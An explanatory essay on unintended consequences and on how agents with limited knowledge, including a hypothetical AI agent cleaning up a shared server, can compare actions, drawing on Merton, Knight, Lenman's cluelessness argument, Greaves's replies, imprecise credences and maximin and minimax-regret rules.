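# Unintended consequences: how agents with limited knowledge should judge their actions

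## What are unintended consequences, and why can an agent not foresee them all?

An unintended consequence is an effect of an action that the agent was not trying to bring about. An agent is anything that chooses between actions, such as a person, a government, a company or a computer program. Some unintended consequences are welcome. In Adam Smith's famous example of the "invisible hand", traders who seek only their own gain end up serving the public. Most writing on the subject concerns unwelcome consequences. In 1692, for example, the philosopher John Locke urged the defeat of a parliamentary bill to cut the maximum rate of interest from 6 to 4 per cent. He thought that borrowers, whom the bill was supposed to help, would bear the cost of getting round it, and that less credit would be available to the extent that people obeyed it. The American sociologist Robert K. Merton was the first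 to treat the topic systematically, in 1936.

### Side effects, second-order effects and surprises

A side effect is an effect of an action that the agent was not trying to achieve, whether or not the agent foresaw it. A doctor who prescribes an antihistamine for hay fever wants to stop the sneezing. The patient's drowsiness is a side effect, even though the doctor knows about it.

A second-order effect happens when people or systems respond to an action's first effects. Rob Norton, in an encyclopedia entry for the economics library Econlib, gives the example of plywood after a hurricane. Prices jump, people are outraged, and the authorities cap the price. The first effect is cheaper plywood. But suppliers from outside the region, who would have brought plywood in quickly at the higher price, now have less reason to make the trip, so the town runs short of plywood. Some second-order effects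 are intended, and so are not side effects. For example, a government may tax petrol so that people will drive less.

People can also respond to an action in ways that work against its purpose. After the *Exxon Valdez* oil spill of 1989, many coastal American states imposed unlimited liability for spills on tanker operators. Royal Dutch/Shell then began hiring independent ships for deliveries to the United States instead of using its own fleet, and oil specialists feared that other reputable shippers would leave the trade to operators with leaky ships and doubtful insurance. Norton concludes from these incentives that spills probably became more likely, but the entry gives no spill counts to support this.

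"Unintended" and "unforeseen" do not mean the same thing. Drowsiness that is a known side effect of a drug is unintended but foreseen. A rash that no trial of the drug had ever recorded would be both unintended and unforeseen. An effect cannot be intended but unforeseen, because nobody can aim at something they have not thought of. Merton used only "unanticipated" in his 1936 paper but later used it interchangeably with "unintended", and social scientists now mostly write "unintended" for both meanings.

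This loses a distinction, because an effect that somebody foresaw and accepted was a choice. Since 1962 the US Food and Drug Administration has required proof that new drugs are effective as well as safe, which delays them by years. Norton holds that patients die as a result and that regulators and legislators knowingly accept this. One can dispute whether they are right to, since the same rule keeps useless drugs off the market, but the deaths would not be unforeseen. Whether it matters morally that an effect was intended is a separate question from whether anyone foresaw it.

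### Merton's five sources

Merton's paper, *The Unanticipated Consequences of Purposive Social Action*, was about surprises, and it traced them to five sources.

The simplest cause is ignorance, where the agent lacks a fact that the outcome depends on. People brought cane toads to Australia to control pests in the cane fields, without knowing how the toads would behave there. The toads failed to control the pests and became a serious pest themselves. Another cause is error, where the agent analyses the situation badly or applies a habit that worked in earlier cases to one where it doesn't. In 1996 the internet provider AOL introduced a profanity filter that stopped residents of Scunthorpe, a town in the north of England, from opening accounts because the filter detected an obscene word inside the town's name.

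Merton called the next source the "imperious immediacy of interest". An agent wants the intended result so badly that it chooses to ignore other effects. The Econlib entry illustrates this with the drug rules just described, but they are a poor example because, by the entry's own account, the people responsible do consider other effects. Its example of steel quotas fits better. A government set on protecting its steelworkers from cheap imports has little desire to ask who buys steel, and American carmakers ended up paying more for steel than their foreign competitors did.

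Basic values can also keep an agent from considering consequences, because the agent feels bound to act in a certain way. Merton's example was the Protestant ethic of hard work and self-denial. People who work hard and spend little grow rich, and their wealth then weakens their self-denial.

The last source of unintended consequences is that a prediction can change what it predicts. In the twentieth century, warnings that population growth would lead to mass starvation helped spur the agricultural research that has since made such starvation unlikely. Merton later coined the term "self-fulfilling prophecy" for the reverse case, such as when a rumour that a bank is about to fail leads depositors to withdraw their money, and the bank fails as a result.

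The list sorts cases by source but does not measure how often each source occurs. It also helps show which unintended consequences more information could prevent. Research would have helped with the toads. It helps much less when an agent would rather not know, or when its principles forbid the question. A forecaster can have every relevant fact and still be wrong, because publishing the forecast can change the outcome. Merton did not conclude that planning is hopeless. He thought that no blanket verdict for or against it was justified.

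### Four limits on what an agent knows

Before Merton asked why people fail to anticipate consequences, the economist Frank Knight (1921) had asked in *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit* what they would have to get right to succeed. An agent must perceive the present situation, infer what would happen if it did nothing, infer what difference its action would make, and carry out the action as planned. Knight thought that people do none of these things with complete accuracy. The inference about doing nothing is easy to overlook. A driver who takes a back road and arrives late has learned that the back road was slow, but not whether the main road would have been slower.

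How badly an agent is placed depends on what kind of knowledge it lacks, and it helps to separate four situations.

An agent facing **known odds** does not know what will happen but knows how likely each outcome is. In *The Economics and Philosophy of Risk*, the philosopher H. Orri Stefánsson gives the example of a European roulette wheel, where the ball has a 1 in 37 chance of landing in pocket number 5. Stefánsson admits that "known" must be read somewhat loosely. If an operation has succeeded for 99 per cent of a million similar patients, a patient can reasonably act as if the chance of success were 99 per cent, even though the true chance for that patient may be unknowable. Known odds are the mildest of the four limits. Knight pointed out that a business that knows the probability of every kind of loss can average its losses over many ventures and treat them as another fixed cost.

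An agent facing **vague odds** can list the possible outcomes but has no firm probabilities for them. Someone betting on a football match knows that the result will be a home win, an away win or a draw. But the result may depend on whether a hot-headed midfielder gets sent off, and the bettor can infer little about the player's mood today from a record of red cards in 10 per cent of past games. Knight proposed calling uncertainty "risk" when we can measure it and keeping the word "uncertainty" for when we can't, and economists have largely adopted this usage.

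Sometimes an agent fails to foresee an outcome because it has never thought of it. Stefánsson's example is solar geo-engineering, the proposal to cool the planet by reflecting sunlight away from it. Doing so would plausibly have important outcomes that nobody has thought of yet. Decision theorists call this unawareness. It differs from thinking an outcome improbable, since an agent can't assign a probability to an outcome it hasn't thought of. An agent can still suspect that it is unaware of some outcomes, because earlier technologies and policies of the same kind had consequences that nobody had thought of.

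**Faulty reasoning.** An agent may have adequate information and draw the wrong conclusion from it. A roulette player can know that each number has a 1 in 37 chance on every spin, yet feel sure that 5 is "due" because it hasn't come up for a long time. This limit affects the others, because the agent uses the same fallible reasoning to judge how accurate its probability estimates are and how complete its list of possible outcomes is.

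Experience reduces these limits only where the agent can observe the effects of its actions. *What consequences?*, an essay on charitable giving, sorts effects by how hard they are to observe: those that soon reach the people an action is meant for, those that soon reach others, and those that come much later. In 2017 the Against Malaria Foundation, a charity, funded the distribution of more than 12 million bed nets in Uganda. One can count malaria cases afterwards, but it is far harder to find out whether the free nets disrupted local suppliers or how they affected the country's politics over the following decades. The essay presents these effects only as possibilities, but a charity that never observes such effects will not get better at predicting them.

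### Credence, expected value and an example

The usual way to reason about uncertain effects starts with credences, which are degrees of belief expressed as probabilities between 0 and 1. Someone whose credence in rain tomorrow is 0.7 would regard about 70p as a fair price for a ticket that pays £1 if it rains.

The expected value of an action is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by that outcome's probability. For example, a £1 bet on number 5 at roulette, at the standard payout, gains the player £35 with probability 1/37 and loses the £1 with probability 36/37. The expected value is 35/37 − 36/37 = −1/37 of a pound, a loss of just under 3p. This is the player's average loss per spin over many spins, not the result of any single spin.

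When a choice comes up only once, the average result over many repetitions is a weak argument for picking the option with the highest expected value. The standard defence instead relies on a theorem that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved. Suppose an agent's preferences between gambles meet a few conditions, such as that if it likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, then it likes A at least as much as C. Then we can assign numbers to the outcomes so that the agent always prefers the gamble with the higher expected value. The numbers measure how desirable the outcomes are to the agent, and they need not be proportional to amounts of money.

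One of the conditions implies that no outcome is so bad that an agent should refuse every gamble that includes it, however small the chance. Many people resist this because they would not stake their life against £10 at any odds. Yet Stefánsson observes that the same people would presumably cross a street to pick up a £10 note, even though crossing carries a very small chance of death. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) describes expected utility theory, the formal version of this approach, as the prevailing theory of how to choose means to one's ends. It also lists four standing challenges to the theory, including what to do when probabilities are imprecise.

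This invented example applies the calculation to side effects. A company asks an AI agent to free disk space on a shared server. The agent finds a large folder of old files, which someone still needs with probability *p*. It can delete the files, move them to an archive, or leave them where they are. Deleting them frees the most space and is worth 10, in arbitrary units, but if someone needs them, the company loses 1,000. Archiving them is worth 8 because it takes some work and storage, and if someone needs them, the company loses 20 in time spent retrieving them. Leaving them achieves nothing and is worth 0.

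| Action | Value if nobody needs the files | Value if someone does | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete | 10 | 10 − 1,000 = −990 | 10 − 1000*p* |
| Archive | 8 | 8 − 20 = −12 | 8 − 20*p* |
| Leave | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The last column is the sum of the two middle columns, weighted by 1 − *p* and *p*. For deletion, that gives 10(1 − *p*) − 990*p*, which simplifies to 10 − 1000*p*. For archiving, 8(1 − *p*) − 12*p* simplifies to 8 − 20*p*.

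All four limits can arise in this case. If the company has logged thousands of clean-ups and staff later asked for one folder in every 200, the agent has something close to known odds. If the folder belongs to a project unlike any in the log, the agent has only a vague idea of *p*. A payroll program might read one of the files once a year, so that deleting it would stop everybody's wages. If nobody has thought of this, the table has no column for it. The agent may also confuse two folders with similar names and reach the wrong answer despite correct arithmetic. A second-order effect is possible too, since staff who have lost files may start to keep spare copies of everything on the shared server, which then fills up faster than before.

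### Why artificial agents cannot escape the problem

An artificial agent chooses its actions using a model of its surroundings and of how its actions affect them. Saisubramanian, Zilberstein and Kamar (2020), in *Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems*, argue that any such model is bound to be incomplete, whether engineers write it by hand or a machine learns it from data. Their opening example is a self-driving car that yields to pedestrians and obeys the traffic rules, but drives fast through a puddle and soaks people on the pavement. If the car's aim is to save travel time, driving fast through puddles is its best choice, because nothing in its model represents soaking pedestrians as bad.

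Some unintended consequences come from missing knowledge rather than a badly chosen goal. Self-driving cars in Boston stopped for seagulls that stood in the road and would not move. Avoiding collisions was a good goal, but the cars lacked the knowledge that they could edge forward and startle the birds. Engineers later added it.

Saisubramanian and colleagues give three reasons why an agent may know nothing about its side effects beforehand. First, they are inherently hard to identify in advance. Second, agents often work in environments unlike those where their developers trained and tested them. Third, whether an effect is unwelcome can depend on the user's preferences, which vary between people and cultures and are hard to write down. In South Korea, a robot vacuum cleaner sucked in the hair of a woman sleeping on the floor, a problem that people discovered only after they began using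 such machines in Asia.

These cases are old, and the machines were simple by the standards of 2026. The argument is also practical, not a proof. Nobody has yet described an open environment completely, and an enormous number of things could matter in one. A more capable agent will leave out less, but there is no reason to think its description will be complete. Knight made much the same point about people. The world holds more combinations of things than any finite mind could survey, so people assume that things alike in some respects will be alike in others, which works most of the time. The vacuum cleaner used a crude version of this assumption when it treated hair as dust.

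Saisubramanian and colleagues distinguish observing an effect from recognising it as a side effect. For example, a robot may detect that it has scratched a wall but have no information that people dislike scratches. Similarly, the agent on the shared server can confirm that the folder is now empty, but its model may contain nothing that marks this as a loss.

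## Do unforeseeable effects make every choice a guess?

An agent that deletes a folder without knowing that a payroll program reads it could have found that out first. Many other effects would escape any investigation, because they lie decades or centuries ahead and depend on countless accidents in between. In *Consequentialism and Cluelessness* (2000), the philosopher James Lenman argued that these distant effects far outweigh the ones we can foresee, so we have no idea which of our actions will turn out for the best. Philosophers call this cluelessness.

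Lenman aimed his argument at consequentialism, the view that the right action is the one with the best consequences. But the problem also affects other moral theories because, as Hilary Greaves points out in *Cluelessness* (2016), any plausible moral theory gives consequences some weight. Even someone who cares only about their own family faces the same difficulty on a smaller scale.

### Lenman's argument

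Suppose you stop on your way home to help an old lady across the road. For the rest of the day, you both get everywhere at slightly different times than you would have. You delay other people by a few seconds, and they delay others. Some of these people were going to conceive a child that day, and a delay of a few seconds will almost certainly change which sperm fertilises the egg, so a different child is born. Everything this child does that the other would not have done is an effect of your choice to stop, and the number of people whose existence depends on that choice grows with each generation.

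This example comes from Greaves, but the mechanism is the one in Lenman's argument, which MIT OpenCourseWare's *Notes on Lenman, "Consequentialism and Cluelessness"* (2009) break down into steps. The main ones are these:

1. Actions that change who is born, and the actions that lead up to them, normally have massive effects that nobody can trace.
2. Many of the most morally important actions, such as killing someone or having a child, change who is born. A very large number of trivial actions lead up to such changes.
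3. So the foreseeable effects of these actions are a drop in the ocean of their actual effects.
4. According to consequentialism, the right action is the one with the best actual consequences.
5. So if consequentialism is true, we can hardly ever tell whether we are acting rightly.

Lenman then applies this argument to Hitler's decision to start the Holocaust. That decision changed who was born on an enormous scale, so a consequentialist would have to say that we can hardly tell whether it was wrong. But we can clearly tell that it was, so Lenman concludes that consequentialism is false.

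The economist Tyler Cowen argues in *The Epistemic Problem Does Not Refute Consequentialism* (2006) that small changes can spread through history as long as a very small number of individuals matter. Tolstoy suggested that even the "great men" of history made no difference, and some systems do absorb disturbances. A driver who speeds through a yellow light, for example, may simply wait longer at the next red one. But if one of Hitler's ancestors had stopped to pick one more daisy, Europe would be a very different place today, even though most of the effects might have faded.

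The MIT notes discuss another response, which is to count fewer things as consequences. In everyday speech, we often treat a chain of causes as broken once another person makes a free choice. On that view, a dictator's crimes are not consequences of helping his great-grandmother across the road. But the notes also give consequentialists a reason to reject this view. Our reasons to send famine relief don't seem to depend on whether a drought or a corrupt government caused the famine, so it is hard to see why a harm should stop counting because someone else's choice came in between.

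### Ripples and random walks

Greaves rejects two quick replies to the argument. One is that effects fade with time, like ripples on a pond. The philosopher G. E. Moore suggested this tentatively in 1903, and J. J. C. Smart asserted it more confidently in 1973. If they were right, nearly all of the difference between two actions would come from effects soon after the choice. But replacing one child with another already makes more difference to the world than one safe crossing of the road, and later generations add more replacements.

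The other reply is that the effects are large but cancel out, since some are good and others bad. Random walks show why this fails. A random walk is a sum of many independent steps, each equally likely to go up or down.

Suppose that helping the old lady, rather than walking on, has 10,000 unforeseeable effects. Each is equally likely to make the world better by 1 or worse by 1, independently of the others. The expected value of their sum is 0, but the sum itself is rarely close to 0. Its standard deviation, a measure of how widely it varies, is √10,000, or 100. Its average size, ignoring its sign, is about √(2 × 10,000/π), or 80.

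There is a great deal of cancelling here, since 10,000 effects in the same direction would add up to 10,000. But what remains is still large compared with the crossing. If the crossing is worth 1, then helping turns out worse than walking on whenever S is −2 or lower, which has a probability of 49.6 per cent. (S can't be −1, because an even number of steps always gives an even sum.)

Adding more effects makes things worse, because the average size of the sum grows with the square root of their number:

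| Unforeseeable effects | Average size of their sum | Chance that they outweigh a benefit of 1 | Chance that they outweigh a benefit of 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 8 | 46% | 0% |
| 10,000 | 80 | 49.6% | 2% |
| 1,000,000 | 798 | 49.96% | 42% |

Real effects differ in size and are not independent. For example, much of what a person does reflects the same character. This does not reduce the problem, because effects that tend to go in the same direction cancel less than independent ones. Greaves concludes that for any two actions, we can never be justified in being much more than 50 per cent confident that one will in fact have the better consequences.

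### Better in fact and better in expectation

An agent can choose by expected value, which depends on its credences at the time. Greaves accepts that every choice would be close to a guess if the agent had to know which action would turn out better, but denies that it needs to know this.

She argues that unforeseeable effects do not change which action has the higher expected value. Helping the old lady might lead, through a long chain of accidents, to a murderous dictator in the 22nd century. But for each such story, there is an equally plausible one in which walking on leads to the dictator. An agent with no reason to favour either story should give them equal credence, so the possible harm lowers the expected value of both actions by the same amount.

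The agent's expectations about unforeseeable effects cancel out, even though the actual effects almost certainly don't. In the example, helping has only a 50.4 per cent chance of turning out better, but its expected advantage is 1 + 0 = 1, however many unforeseeable effects there are.

The argument covers only effects that the agent has no reason to link to one action more than the other. Greaves therefore counts even a very unlikely effect as foreseeable when there is clear overall reason to think one action makes it more likely. A drunk driver will probably get home safely, but the chance of a fatal crash still belongs in the calculation because drinking increases it.

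Lenman anticipated replies based on expected value. According to the MIT notes, he thought that following expected value could be justified only if it actually produces the best results, and we are clueless about that too. One response is that expected value may be the correct standard for judging an action in its own right, because it reflects the information the agent had. Another is that, if the twin argument is sound, no other rule available to the agent can be expected to do better.

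Lenman also objected that it is sophistry to treat an expected value of zero that comes from total ignorance like one that comes from knowing that an action makes no difference. The two situations are very different, but the difference is in how much an agent would gain from more information. An agent who knows there are no hidden effects gains nothing from looking for them. The agent in the example would gain about 39 on average by learning S before choosing, because it could then avoid helping whenever the result would be bad. If it can't learn S, the best choice is the same in both situations.

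In *Consequentialism, Cluelessness, Clumsiness, and Counterfactuals*, the philosopher Alan Hájek (2024) thinks that Greaves and Lenman concede too much when they suppose that one action would in fact have had better consequences than another. Suppose you helped an old lady instead of going to the pub. If chance plays a role in the world, there is no fact about how a coin tossed after your visit to the pub would have landed, let alone about which children people would have conceived. Even if the laws of nature settle everything, "going to the pub" does not specify the millisecond you would have walked in, and a difference in timing that small could change all of later history.

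If Hájek is right, the actual-consequences standard in Lenman's argument has a worse problem than our ignorance, because there is often no fact about what would have happened. In his example, a psychopath connects a doomsday device to a fair coin. It isn't true that billions of people would die, only that they might, with a probability of one half. A standard that considers only what would happen misses much of what is wrong with the act. Hájek's argument is controversial, since some philosophers hold that there are facts about what would have happened, but it makes judging actions by probabilities more attractive.

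### The principle of indifference

Greaves's reply relies on some form of the principle of indifference, which holds that an agent with no more reason to believe one possibility than another should give them equal credence. If you know only that someone is about to toss a coin, your credence in heads should be 1/2. Without a principle like this, it is hard to criticise someone who admits they have no relevant evidence but has a credence of 0.9 that helping the old lady will produce the dictator.

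Lenman and many other philosophers reject the principle because of the problem of multiple partitions. A partition is a way of dividing up the possibilities. Suppose you know only that someone is about to take a book from a shelf, and that each book's cover has a single colour. If you divide the possibilities into "red" and "not red", the principle gives you a credence of 1/2 in red. If you divide them into ten colours, it gives you a credence of 1/10 in red, which contradicts the first answer.

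One could reply that the principle applies only to natural partitions. Greaves thinks that neither way of dividing up the books is natural, since nothing settles whether turquoise is a separate colour from blue and green, so the principle may not apply to them. Quantities like length are a harder case for this reply. Suppose a square field has sides between 0 and 2 kilometres long. If every length is equally likely, the probability that the sides are shorter than 1 kilometre is 1/2. If instead every area between 0 and 4 square kilometres is equally likely, the probability that the area is less than 1 square kilometre is 1/4. But the sides are shorter than 1 kilometre exactly when the area is less than 1 square kilometre, and neither length nor area seems the more natural choice.

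Greaves replies that these cases refute only an unrestricted principle of indifference. Nearly every true principle is a special case of some false generalisation, so the falsity of the general version is little evidence against a restricted one. She also argues that science needs indifference reasoning. To judge from a trial how likely it is that a drug works, one must start with some degree of belief before the trial, and the standard choice is a "flat" one that favours no result. This argument will persuade only those who agree that trials are meant to guide degrees of belief, and statisticians disagree about that.

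The case of the old lady gives the restricted principle better support. The book example causes trouble because we can split "not red" into many colours while leaving "red" whole. We can't divide the dictator stories unevenly in this way, because any detail we add to the story in which helping produces the dictator can also go into the story in which walking on does. Dividing the possibilities more finely therefore leaves the two sides balanced. Greaves admits that she can't state a general rule for when indifference reasoning is sound, but we can recognise a clear case without the rule, and this looks like one.

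### Can one answer Lenman without it?

Other replies to Lenman try to show that foreseeable effects can guide us without first arguing that the unforeseeable ones balance in expectation. Cowen imagines a suicide bomber about to set off a nuclear device in Manhattan. Stopping the bomber will change who is born and might lead to another Hitler, but nobody would be relieved to hear that the bomb had gone off. Cowen concludes that a large enough foreseeable benefit gives us a reason to act even when the distant future is extremely uncertain.

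Cowen contrasts this with Lenman's D-Day example. A commander must choose between two beaches, and the future of civilisation may depend on the choice, but there is no military reason to prefer either. Landing at one of them will break a dog's leg. Lenman thinks the dog gives the commander at best an extremely weak reason to choose the other beach. Cowen traces this intuition to the Principle of Roughness: when two options differ in complex ways and seem about equally good, a small improvement to one need not make it better overall. Someone who ranks Beethoven and Mozart as roughly equal doesn't have to change their mind after finding one more short piano piece by Beethoven. The principle discounts only small benefits, so it gives no reason to ignore the bomb.

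Joanna Burch-Brown, in *Clues for Consequentialists* (2014), worries that larger actions will also tend to have larger hidden consequences. This matters because, as the last column of the table shows, a benefit of 200 is fairly safe against 10,000 hidden effects but not against a million. It isn't obvious that hidden effects grow in this way, since even a trivial act can change the whole future population, but over a long enough future they would swamp even a very large benefit.

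Cowen also argues from the possibility that the world will end soon, for example because an asteroid hits it. If everything further off is incalculable, he says, we should decide by the case in which there is no distant future, and in that case we should stop the bomber. But suppose the chance of an early end is 1 per cent. The other 99 per cent still contributes to the expected value of stopping the bomber, and we can be sure the total is positive only if that contribution is zero or positive. To treat an incalculable contribution as zero, Cowen needs something like the indifference reasoning that Lenman rejects.

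Burch-Brown's own reply draws on statistical theory. She argues that certain patterns of action tend to have better consequences, and that we should adopt strategies based on them. A strategy could be a rule, a character trait or a way of going about things. This challenges the inference that, because we can't foresee the effects of single acts, consequences can't guide us at all. We can predict the average of many die rolls without being able to predict any one of them.

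If you help 40,000 people like the old lady in the example, each with a foreseen benefit of 1 and 10,000 independent hidden effects, the foreseen benefits total 40,000. The hidden effects together have a standard deviation of only 20,000, so the net effect has about a 98 per cent chance of being positive.

However, this works only if good and bad hidden effects are equally likely. Suppose each hidden effect had a 50.01 per cent chance of being bad. The 10,000 effects of a single act would then have an expected value of −2, enough to outweigh the benefit of 1, and repeating the act many times would make overall harm nearly certain. Nobody could detect such a small bias in effects that lie centuries ahead. Burch-Brown's strategies therefore also depend on an assumption about effects that we can't observe. She recognises that the statistics apply only to events that behave as if they followed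 a stable probability distribution, and that it is hard to say exactly when events do.

Dorsey (2012), in *Consequentialism, metaphysical realism and the argument from cluelessness*, disputes the final step, that our ignorance shows consequentialism to be false. We can't prove to a sceptic that the physical world exists, but few people conclude that it doesn't. Dorsey argues that cluelessness should trouble consequentialists no more than this scepticism troubles people who believe in a mind-independent world. This is a good defence of consequentialism as a theory, since an action could be right without anyone being able to tell.

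It is less useful to an agent that has to choose. Most of us think the physical world is very unlikely to be an illusion, whereas the random walk gives us a positive reason to think that hidden effects will reverse the result of a small good deed almost half the time. An agent still needs some reason to act on the effects it can see, and in the old lady's case, Greaves's twin argument remains the best one available.

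### Complex cluelessness

That argument fails when the unforeseeable effects are not symmetrical. Greaves calls cases like the old lady's "simple" and contrasts them with "complex cluelessness", which arises between two actions A and B under three conditions:

1. We have some reasons to think that the unforeseeable effects of A would tend to be substantially better than those of B.
2. We have some reasons to think that the unforeseeable effects of B would tend to be substantially better than those of A.
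3. It is unclear how to weigh these reasons against each other.

Her main example is the Against Malaria Foundation, the charity that pays for bed nets. The standard estimate of its benefit counts the malaria deaths that nets prevent among children under five. But saving a child's life also affects the size of the population. It adds one person for perhaps 60 years, and that person may have children, though parents may choose to have fewer children when fewer die. Even if the population ends up larger, there are serious arguments both that this is good and that it is bad, and the effects on everyone else could be greater than the benefit to the child. Foreign funding for health care might also make governments less inclined to provide it and citizens less inclined to demand it.

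A calculation with invented numbers shows why this is harder than the case of the old lady. Let the benefit to the child be 1, and let the population effects be worth +5 if a larger population is good and −5 if it is bad. If *q* is the agent's credence that it is good, the expected value of saving the child is 1 + 5*q* − 5(1 − *q*), or 10*q* − 4. This is positive if *q* is above 0.4 and negative if it is below. Someone with a credence of 0.45 should pay for the nets and someone with a credence of 0.35 should not, and the arguments about population don't establish which of them is right.

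Greaves rejects using the principle of indifference to set *q* at 0.5. She argues that the case for the world having too many people is not symmetric with the case for it having too few, because the two rely on different evidence and considerations. She also argues that no plausible principle requires equal credence in a claim and its denial whenever the arguments are inconclusive.

Elaine Yim (2019), in *The Cluelessness Objection Revisited*, argues that the distinction between simple and complex cases fails because a simple case can turn into a complex one. The old lady may tell her grandchildren about the stranger who helped her. Children who hear such stories may grow up to be more charitable, and may later give to the charities whose effects are hard to assess. The opposite effect is less plausible, because seeing kindness is more likely to make people kind than unkind.

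Yim's objection shows that it is a mistake to sort whole actions into simple and complex, because the same act can have both random effects, such as a change in which child a passer-by conceives, and systematic ones, such as the example it sets. The twin argument still holds for the random effects, which were the basis of Lenman's argument. If the systematic effects tend in one direction, that tendency is foreseeable on Greaves's definition, and the agent can take it into account. The difficulty returns only if the chain of consequences leads to large effects in both directions. Those effects count for less the less likely the chain is, though very large effects could still matter at a tiny probability. Yim's objection therefore means that Greaves's argument covers fewer choices, but not that every choice is a guess.

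Greaves is much less confident about what to do in complex cases. On the traditional view, a rational agent settles on a value for *q* and picks the action with the higher expected value. She grants that this view may be correct, but it does not explain why such choices feel so uncomfortable, or why some people give less to charity because they doubt that their donations do any good. She therefore explores the idea that the agent should have a range of values for *q*, which requires new rules for choosing.

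Greaves also notices that her three conditions hold for many ordinary decisions, such as which job to take, whether to have children or whether a government should raise taxes to pay for schools. There are good arguments on both sides and no agreed way to weigh them, but most people make a judgement and live with it. She draws no firm conclusion. Donors may worry too much, or the three conditions may not capture what is troubling about cases like the bed nets.

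The strength of a claim of cluelessness also matters. The essay *Why I favor fallibilism over cluelessness* distinguishes a question that someone has not yet managed to answer from one that nobody could judge reasonably, however carefully they investigated. Greaves's third condition requires only that it be unclear how to weigh the reasons, so the bed-net example can meet it even if further investigation could lead to a reasonable judgement. Researchers have tried to estimate how a fall in child deaths affects birth rates, and better estimates would settle part of the dispute, but not whether a larger population is a good thing, which is partly a disagreement about values.

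## How can actions be compared when probabilities are vague or outcomes unimagined?

In Greaves's bed-net example, the answer depended on *q*, the credence that a larger population is a good thing, and the arguments did not settle what *q* should be. The agent on the shared server can face the same problem. Suppose the folder belongs to a project unlike any in the company's log, and the evidence shows only that the probability *p* that someone still needs the files is between 0.1 and 5 per cent. Across that range, the expected value of deleting them falls from 9 to −40, and that of archiving them falls from 7.98 to 7. The two are equal when 10 − 1000*p* = 8 − 20*p*, which gives a *p* of about 0.2 per cent. Deleting is better than archiving only if *p* is lower than that, and the evidence does not establish whether it is.

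### Imprecise credences

One response is to deny that an agent must have a single credence. An imprecise credence is a belief represented by a set of probabilities, here every value of *p* from 0.1 to 5 per cent. Greaves calls the full set of an agent's probability functions its "representor". On this view, when the evidence doesn't favour one probability over another, the agent should keep them all.

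This is different from being unsure which probability is correct. An agent that is unsure can weight each value of *p* by how likely it seems and use the average to calculate expected values. If it treats all the values as equally likely, the average is 2.55 per cent, and archiving has the higher expected value, at 7.49 compared with −15.5 for deletion. But an agent that thinks low values are much more likely might get an average of 0.15 per cent, and then deletion has the higher expected value, at 8.5 compared with 7.97. Defenders of imprecise credences reply that the weights need evidence too, and that an agent with no evidence about where *p* lies within the range has no evidence for the weights.

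Imprecise credences also explain why a small improvement often fails to settle a hard choice. Suppose archiving becomes cheaper, which adds 0.5 to its value whatever happens. Its expected value now runs from 8.48 down to 7.5, but deletion still beats it when *p* is 0.1 per cent. If the two options had been exactly equal, any improvement would have broken the tie. Cowen described the same pattern for Beethoven and Mozart in his Principle of Roughness.

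### Three rules of permissibility

With a precise credence, an agent may take any action that no other action beats in expected value. Greaves compares three ways to extend this to a set of credences:

- **Liberal:** an action is permissible unless some other action has a higher expected value on every probability in the set.
- **Restrictive:** an action is permissible only if no other action has a higher expected value on any probability in the set.
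- **Supervaluational:** an action is definitely permissible if it passes the restrictive test. It is definitely impermissible if, on every probability in the set, some other action does better. In all other cases it is indeterminate whether the action is permissible, much as it can be indeterminate whether a man with thinning hair is bald.

(The printed definition of the supervaluational rule has "all" where the restrictive test needs "any", but only "any" gives the verdicts that Greaves goes on to draw.)

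| Action | Expected value at *p* = 0.1% | Expected value at *p* = 5% | Liberal | Restrictive | Supervaluational |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delete | 9 | −40 | Permissible | Impermissible | Indeterminate |
| Archive | 7.98 | 7 | Permissible | Impermissible | Indeterminate |
| Leave | 0 | 0 | Impermissible | Impermissible | Impermissible |

All three rules exclude leaving the files alone, because archiving them is better at every value of *p*. So an agent with vague odds can still reject some options, but none of the rules gives it a reason to archive the files rather than delete them.

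Greaves judges the rules by whether they explain the discomfort people feel when they are clueless. Under the liberal rule, the agent may take either action and has to pick arbitrarily. But people make arbitrary choices all the time without distress. In an old story, Buridan's ass starves between two equally good meals because it has no reason to prefer either, whereas most of us would just eat one.

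The restrictive rule turns the choice into a dilemma, since every option is wrong. Moral dilemmas are usually painful because every option involves something terrible, such as killing someone, but archiving a folder is not terrible. If nothing else distinguishes the options, the agent might as well pick one arbitrarily under this rule too.

Greaves finds the supervaluational rule the most promising. Under this rule, an agent who wants to act permissibly has no settled fact about what is permissible to guide them, which sounds like a reason for discomfort. She describes her exploration as very preliminary, and even if the rule explains the discomfort well, it may not help anyone decide.

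The liberal and supervaluational rules can also exclude different options. Suppose the agent could compress the files with an unreliable tool, an option worth 8.4 − 300*p*. Compression is better than archiving when *p* is 0.1 per cent (8.1 against 7.98) and better than deletion when *p* is 5 per cent (−6.6 against −40). Neither alternative is better than compression throughout the range, so the liberal rule permits compression. But at every value of *p*, either deletion or archiving is better, so the supervaluational rule forbids it. This counts against the liberal rule, because the agent can be sure that compression is not the best option.

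### Worst cases and regrets

An agent that needs a definite answer can use a rule based on the ends of the range. In *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories Are Underdetermined*, the economist Manski (2026) describes two such rules for governments and doctors who find no single probability distribution credible. Decision theorists agree, he writes, that nobody should choose a dominated action, but choosing among the rest is harder. An action is dominated if some other action does at least as well in every possible state of the world and better in at least one.

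The **maximin** rule picks the action whose worst case is best. An action's regret in a given state is how far it falls short of the best action in that state. The **minimax regret** rule picks the action whose largest regret is smallest.

In the disk example, we can treat each value of *p* as a state and the expected value as the result. The worst case is −40 for deletion and 7 for archiving, so archiving is the better choice under maximin. It is also the better choice under minimax regret, because its expected value is at most 1.02 below that of deletion, when *p* is 0.1 per cent, while the expected value of deletion can be 47 below that of archiving.

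The two rules come apart when the range is narrower. Suppose the agent learns that *p* is at most 0.25 per cent:

| Action | Worst case, *p* up to 5% | Largest regret, *p* up to 5% | Worst case, *p* up to 0.25% | Largest regret, *p* up to 0.25% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delete | −40 | 47 | 7.5 | 0.45 |
| Archive | 7 | 1.02 | 7.95 | 1.02 |
| Leave | 0 | 9 | 0 | 9 |

Maximin still selects archiving, but minimax regret now selects deletion. The agent could end up 0.45 worse off by deleting than by archiving, but 1.02 worse off by archiving than by deleting. The second figure doesn't affect maximin, which leaves out what the agent gives up by being careful.

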